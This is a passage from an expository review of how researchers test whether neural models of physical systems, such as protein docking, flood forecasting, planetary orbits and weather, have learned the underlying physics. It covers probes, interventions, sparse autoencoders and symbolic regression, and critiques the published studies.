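A further experiment shows how much a missing input can matter. Without the sequences of related proteins, Boltz-2 placed the small molecule correctly in 2% of 50 cases from single-structure families and 66% of 50 cases from well-covered ones. Adding those sequences raised the first figure to 46% but did not change the second. The remaining 20-point gap may be partly because the single-structure cases are harder. A classical docking program, which relies on a simple scoring formula, had a gap of about 24 points on the same proteins, although its task was easier because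 it received the protein's measured structure.

These results suggest an explanation for the 2025 study's findings. Even with the pocket changed, the rest of the sequence still identifies the family, and nearly every known member of that family binds ATP in the same place. One could test this by making the same changes to proteins from well-covered and poorly covered families. If the model relies on family resemblance to place the molecule, the molecule should stay in the old pocket more often in proteins from well-covered families.

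### Missing physics or an unfamiliar input

In all three fields, many things vary together in ordinary data. Heavy rain tends to occur at certain temperatures, each temperature pattern has matching winds, and a binding pocket sits in a protein similar to those in the training data. A model can predict well from any of these associations. A good probe breaks them by changing one thing alone, but this also makes the input unlike the training data. A single failure therefore cannot show whether the model lacks the physics or the input was just outside its training range.

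Li and colleagues accept this limit for their invented basin. The choice of inputs can even change the outcome of a test. In an early test of a hybrid river model, they had to choose a seasonality value because the probe did not specify one, and changing that value reversed two results.

Changing the input gradually can help separate the explanations. If the flood-forecasting LSTM converted a realistic share of the extra rain into predicted streamflow for storms up to the largest in its training data, but too little for larger ones, the limited range of that data would be the problem. If the share were already too low for ordinary storms, unfamiliar input could not be the explanation.

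Testers can also learn from supplying an input the model lacked. Giving Boltz-2 the related sequences removed nearly half of its failures on unfamiliar protein families. The LSTM responded more strongly to warming when the team also updated the fixed description of the basin's climate. It had evidently learned part of the effect of temperature from differences between warm and cold basins, so warmer daily weather alone did not produce the full response.

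The cause of a failure matters to whoever has to repair the model. Wider training data may help if the model fails on inputs outside its training range, a missing input requires a new measurement, and a violated physical law may require a constraint. The cause matters less to users. Physical laws hold for unfamiliar inputs too, and people in a town downstream need to know that the forecast will be too low in a record storm, whatever the reason.

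## Finding out which strategy the model adopted

A model can also pass tests of its outputs by using a method its designers did not intend. Planetary orbits are the standard example because there are two very different ways to predict them. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. One can therefore fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue round it without ever computing a force. Isaac Newton's method instead computes the acceleration at each moment,

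acceleration = GM/r², directed towards the Sun,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass and r is the distance. The path follows from applying this acceleration step by step.

For a single planet, following an ellipse and applying Newton's laws give the same orbit, so accurate predictions cannot show which method a network uses. The difference matters when a spacecraft fires its engine or a second star passes by, because the old ellipse no longer applies but Newton's laws still do.

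### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own *token*, the unit that a transformer reads and predicts. The training set contained 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the last position.

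To find out whether the network had learned more than orbits, they used *fine-tuning*, which means continuing the training on a small new data set. Many rules fit a small data set, so the way a network generalises from one reveals its inductive bias. Their *inductive bias probe* works as follows:

1. Choose the state φ(x) that the theory assigns to each input x. For a planet and its star, this is six numbers: two for relative position, two for relative velocity, and the two masses.
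2. Make many small data sets D, each with its own rule for turning the state into an output. For the orbits there were 100 data sets of 100 examples, and the rules were linear.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each data set. Call the result m_D.
4. For pairs of other inputs, measure how well the prediction for one input predicts the prediction for the other:

 Î(x_i, x_j) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x_i)), m_D(x_j))].

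 Here E_D is the average over data sets, ℓ is a loss and h is any function from a chosen family.
5. Compute the same quantity, I*, for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.
6. Group the pairs by I* and average Î within each group:

 IB(a, b) = E[Î(x_i, x_j) | a ≤ I*(x_i, x_j) ≤ b].

If the network generalises like the oracle, plotting IB against I* gives a diagonal line.

For the orbits, h left the prediction unchanged and ℓ was the squared difference. If two inputs have almost the same state, Î should be close to zero. It is −0.01 if the copy fine-tuned on one data set predicts 3 and 3.1 for them and the copy fine-tuned on another predicts −1 and −0.9. If the predictions are instead 3 and 5 from the first copy and −1 and 2 from the second, Î is −6.5, and the network treats the inputs as unrelated. Vafa and colleagues found many mismatches like this, and also similar predictions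 for very different states.

They also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. With a finite number of states and outputs of 0 or 1, the probe reduces to two scores:

R-IB = P(same output | same state)
D-IB = 1 − P(same output | different states).

A network that always gives the same output has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so both scores are necessary. Rescaled so that 1 is perfect, the transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves. The transformer was trained to predict legal moves, and it tended to merge boards that this task did not require it to tell apart.

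Earlier training can help a model with new tasks even when the model scores low. On Othello, the trained transformer scored no better than an untrained one on R-IB (0.70 against 0.71) and worse on D-IB (0.62 against 0.84). But when both learned to report which colour had more pieces on the board, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The orbit results include a comparison with the oracle but not with an untrained network, so they do not show how much the orbit training helped.

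### Five false laws of gravitation

Vafa and colleagues then tested for Newton's law directly by fine-tuning the network to predict the force between a planet and its star,

F = GmM/r²,

where m is the planet's mass. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the predictions elsewhere were poor.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression* to its predictions. This is a computer search for a formula that is short and fits a set of numbers accurately. It combines variables and constants using a chosen list of operations, here addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and reciprocals. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five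 did not contain the distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found the correct law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, according to their appendix, the samples are five random selections of 1,000 points from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. That network is a single fixed function, so the differences between the formulas must come from the samples and the search. This kind of search returns a formula even when no simple one fits, and the table of formulas omits their errors. The safer conclusion is that the predictions did not follow Newton's law or, probably, any other short formula.

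### Can a path reveal a planet's mass?

A more basic problem with the force test is that a planet's path does not reveal the planet's mass. Dividing the force by that mass gives the acceleration, GM/r², which does not contain m, so a heavy planet and a light one on the same orbit move identically. The path does reveal the star's mass, because GM = 4π²a³/T², where a is half the length of the ellipse and T is the period. A planet's own mass shows only in its pull on something else, such as another planet or the star. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other and treated the star's motion as negligible.

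In their simulations, the planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000, so the force at a given distance from a given star does too. Even a model that applied Newton's laws perfectly could not compute the force from a planet's path without knowing the planet's mass. The oracle received the masses as inputs, so its success shows that the task is possible with information the transformer did not have. Acceleration would have been a fairer target.

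Three details of the experiments partly answer this objection:

- In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues divided each planet's forces by the largest force on its orbit. The mass then cancels, and the correct answer is an arrow towards the Sun with length (r_min/r)², where r_min is the smallest distance. The missing mass cannot explain the poor predictions here.
- In the larger test, they added two labelled points from each test system to the training data. The product Fr² is constant along an orbit, so one known force determines all the others. But the labels are not part of the network's input. It would have to recognise each orbit and recall the force from training, which is a test of memory as well as physics.
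- They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both moving around their common centre of mass. The heavier body stays closer to the centre, so the ratio of the distances gives the ratio of the masses, and the speed gives the total. The probe results were again poor, and the symbolic regression returned F ∝ m₁/e^r.

The experiment on pairs is the best answer, but it also has a weakness. The two masses add up to about a hundredth of the Sun's, while the range of orbit sizes stayed the same. Two such bodies 20 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun take about 900 years to complete an orbit. In a week, the time step for half the original data, they move less than a fifth of the width of a bin. A network could predict most of these steps well by repeating the last position, so training put little pressure on it to learn any dynamics.

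The mass problem affects the inductive bias probe less clearly, because the effect depends on the units. In solar masses, a planet's mass is at most 0.001 and hardly changes a linear function of the state. If every component of the state were rescaled to have the same spread, mass would matter as much as the others.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) tests a similar transformer with a fairer design. It fine-tunes the model on 25 force values per orbit and includes control models that all receive the same observed velocities and masses.

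### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the way the network received its data. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for two distant ones, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the token representations in Vafa and colleagues' trained network. The probe recovered each coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four clouds when the recovered positions were plotted. They argue that a network cannot compute a force that depends on distance without an accurate map of space. But the original network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have used the coordinates in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe can miss a nonlinear map.

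They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates instead. Errors built up quickly when the network's outputs became its next inputs, so the predicted planet often fell into the star or left the system. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, and the resulting networks predicted orbits better than those trained on bins.

Next, they varied the number of past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

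r_next = 2r_now − r_previous − Δt² GM r_now/|r_now|³.

In the data, GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. For a circular orbit of radius 1, these values give r_next = 1.96 r_now − r_previous. The exact coefficient of r_now is 2 cos 0.2 ≈ 1.9601.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the ellipse, which they described by its length, width and orientation:

| Past positions | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
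|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They conclude that the network with a long history fits ellipses, as Kepler did, while the one with a short history computes forces, as Newton did. The shift between the two methods was gradual at intermediate history lengths.

The networks with longer histories also made more accurate predictions, so choosing the history length by test error would have selected the network that Liu and colleagues call Keplerian. Noise helps to explain its advantage. At the noise level that worked best in their earlier test, 0.1 per coordinate, the combination 2r_now − r_previous has an error of about 0.22 on orbits of size around 1. With a hundred positions, the network can average out much of this noise.

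### What a readable force proves

Every planet in these data orbits a star with GM = 1, so the force per unit mass is −r/|r|³, which depends only on the current position. The network receives that position as an input, so reading the force from its activations shows only that some layer computes suitable nonlinear functions of the input. Even an untrained layer can do this if it has enough neurons, because a linear probe can combine many random nonlinear functions to approximate the force. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of the 0.999 comes from training.

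The network with 100 past positions provides a partial control. It also receives the current position, yet its R² for the force was only about 0.9, so having the current position does not guarantee a score of 0.999. But the gap may be less meaningful than it looks, because a few close passes to the star can dominate the R². Distances from the star range from 0.1 to 3.6, so the force varies by a factor of about 1,300.

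To predict these close passes correctly, a network must calculate more than the force at the planet's current position. At a distance of 0.1, the force term in the step formula is 0.04 × 100 = 4, or 40 times the distance to the star, so the formula would throw the planet far out of its orbit.

The evidence for the ellipse is stronger in one respect, because the network has to combine several positions to determine it. But a network that applied Newton's law instead of Kepler's method could produce the same probe results if it also tracked conserved quantities. In Newtonian mechanics, the length of the ellipse determines the conserved energy, which is −GM/2a per unit of mass, and the orientation is also constant.

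Using stars of different masses would make the test harder to pass, because the network would have to infer each star's mass from the planet's motion. Two past positions would no longer be enough to predict the next one. Given the same two positions, a planet at distance 1 would end its next step about 0.04 closer to the star if GM were 2 instead of 1. Three past positions would be enough, because the network could use them to calculate how sharply the path is already bending.

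### From reading a quantity to changing it

A linear probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. Suppose a hidden layer consists of the position x, the velocity v and the force F, and the output is x + 0.2v. A probe will recover F exactly, but setting F to zero leaves the output unchanged, while raising v by 1 raises the output by 0.2.

Researchers call such a change an *intervention*. In Liu and colleagues' two-position network, one could double the encoded force for a planet at distance 1 and leave the other activations unchanged. If the network uses the force as the step formula does, the next position should move 0.04 towards the star. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not run this test.

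Interventions can mislead too. The direction that encodes force may also carry some information about position, so changing the encoded force also changes the encoded position. A large change can produce activations that never occur in normal use. Later layers may compensate for the change, which would hide that the network normally uses the quantity.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, show how far reading and use can diverge. They first trained 25 small transformers on the rule y = wx, with a different w for each series. Given x₁, y₁ and x₂, a network can find y₂ in two ways:

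y₂ = (y₁/x₁) × x₂ or y₂ = (x₂/x₁) × y₁.

The answers are identical, but only the calculation on the left computes w. Probes could usually read w in the larger networks, but when the team replaced the encoded w with 0.5, the outputs changed as predicted in only four of the 25 networks. They changed partly as predicted in five others and did not change as predicted in the remaining 16.

They then trained transformers on a mass on a spring and asked which numerical method the networks used. For each candidate method, they looked for the coefficients it would have to compute. They checked whether a probe could read these coefficients, whether better networks encoded them better, and how much of the hidden activations the coefficients explained. Finally, they replaced a layer's activations with values calculated from the coefficients alone and ran the rest of the network.

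The best candidate was the matrix exponential, which multiplies the current position and velocity by

cos ωΔt (1/ω) sin ωΔt
−ω sin ωΔt cos ωΔt

to get the next ones, where ω sets the frequency. With activations rebuilt from these four numbers, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing the average. For each of the two rival methods, 11 did.

This is good evidence that the networks use information about ωΔt, but weaker evidence that they use a particular method. The matrix is the exact rule for one step. The other two methods are approximations for short steps, and the steps in the data lasted up to a full period, so an accurate network is very unlikely to have relied on them. A more plausible alternative is the rule from the pendulum example, next = 2 cos(ωΔt) × current − previous. It needs only the cosine, which is also an entry in the matrix, so the experiment does not show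 which of these two rules the networks use. When the team added friction, the matrix explained at most 16% of the variance in the activations, compared with 78% without friction, and they are cautious about generalising.

### Looking inside weather and video models

With a large model, researchers have no short list of methods the model might be using, so they often begin with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied one to the weather model GraphCast. At each point on the globe, it represented 512 activations using at most 32 of 4,096 features.

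One feature was active mainly in tropical cyclones. It scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it matched a map of known cyclones, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. MacMillan and Ouellette then made the feature stronger or weaker at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, and the forecast hurricane strengthened or weakened with it. When the changes were moderate, the storm kept roughly its usual path, and its winds stayed in balance with its pressure. But increasing the feature by 50% made the storm grow without limit.

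The feature therefore affects the forecast, but the preserved balance is harder to interpret. GraphCast learned from weather in which wind and pressure are nearly always in balance, so its later layers may restore the balance whatever happens in the middle layers, a possibility MacMillan and Ouellette raise. They also found features that followed the extent of sea ice, which is not one of GraphCast's inputs, but they did not test whether the forecast uses them.

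The features depend partly on the autoencoder as well. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same GraphCast layer from different random starts. The best cyclone feature was different each time, and its match with the storms' positions ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. The broader pattern was more stable, with several features carrying information about each property of a storm and some carrying information about both its position and its pressure. In deeper layers, the best feature matched the storm's position six hours later better than its current position. This would be expected if the layers gradually turn the present weather into the forecast, but the study measured correlations and did not intervene.

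Other researchers compare activations from contrasting cases without using a dictionary. In *Physics Steering*, Fear (2025) subtracted the activations for one kind of flow from those for another in Walrus, a large model trained on many physical simulations. Adding or removing the resulting direction could create or remove vortices, strengthen or weaken diffusion, and speed up or slow down the simulation. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports a similar test on three models that generate video. In clips where a ball would have rolled left, pushing the activations towards "right" could reverse the ball's direction in all three models.

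These experiments show that researchers can control a physical property through the activations, but not that the model computes it by the right law. A video model could have a usable direction for "rolls right" and still make the ball accelerate incorrectly on a slope. To test for a law, researchers have to check the intervention's result against a predicted amount, such as the 0.04 in the orbit example.

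### Recovering gravitation from a network with built-in structure

Earlier work had recovered force laws from networks by building in more structure. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained graph networks on simulated particles in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). For each pair of particles, the network computes a "message", which is a list of numbers. It then adds up the messages arriving at each particle and converts the total into an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same form, with forces in place of messages, but the messages need not be forces.

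The team compared a standard network, which had 100 numbers in each message, with two constrained versions. One had only as many numbers as there were dimensions of space. The other kept all 100 but had a penalty on their size, which pushed most of them towards zero. The table shows how closely the most variable message components matched the true forces in two dimensions, measured by R²:

| Force | Standard | Short message | Size penalty |
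|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

A message with two numbers has little room for anything except the two components of the force, possibly rotated or stretched, while a message with 100 numbers can spread the same information in countless ways. The standard network may therefore have encoded the force despite its low scores, because the comparison used only two of the 100 numbers in its messages. In most cases, the network with the size penalty also made the best predictions, so the penalty did not reduce accuracy the way the short history did in the orbit experiment.

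Symbolic regression on the messages then recovered many, but not all, of the force laws. An extracted formula can also generalize better than the network it came from. In a separate problem, the team predicted how densely dark matter is packed around a given clump. The network's average error rose from 0.063 to 0.142 on regions denser than any in the training data, while the error of the formula extracted from it rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

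In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They built in two of Newton's laws of motion. For the third law, the network computed one vector for each pair of bodies and applied it to both in opposite directions. For the second, it divided the total on each body by a trainable number that served as the body's mass. Symbolic regression on the vectors returned Newton's law of gravitation. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, and by 1.6% after the team replaced the network with the formula and refitted the masses.

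The masses could be recovered because these bodies pull on each other. The estimates were least accurate for bodies with little influence on the rest, such as Venus and some small moons, and Lemos and colleagues call such masses "unidentifiable". In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, every planet's mass was unidentifiable for the same reason.

The rule of equal and opposite forces also ties each body's mass to its effect on the others. Without the rule, one could double both a planet's mass and the force on it without changing any acceleration. The rule means that doubling the force on the planet also doubles the planet's pull on the Sun, which can be checked against the data.

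### How a constraint changes the choice

The constraints in these experiments made some strategies harder or impossible, so training settled on another. Two past positions leave much less to average over than a hundred, but they do not rule out Kepler's method, because two exact positions are enough to calculate the ellipse when every star has the same mass. A message of only two numbers leaves little room to mix the force with other quantities. Lemos and colleagues' architecture leaves only the force law and the masses to be learned.

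The more physics a designer builds into a network, the less of its result can be credited to learning. Lemos and colleagues built force equals mass times acceleration into their network's architecture, so the network did not discover that law. It did learn how the force depends on distance and on the two masses. Similarly, limiting a network to two positions builds in the assumption that the next position does not depend on the earlier history. That assumption is correct for Liu and colleagues' single kind of star, but with stars of different masses the limit would remove information the network needs.

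The test cases, like a constraint, can influence the choice. Liu and colleagues' comparison favoured the longer history because every test orbit was undisturbed. If some test cases included a spacecraft that briefly fired its engine, a network with two past positions would have only relevant data again after two steps. A network with 100 would have positions from both the old and new ellipses in its input for 20 units of time, or about three revolutions at distance 1. If it relied on fitting one ellipse to the whole history, its predictions would be poor until the old positions had dropped out. This test needs no access to the activations, and it could reverse the ranking by accuracy.
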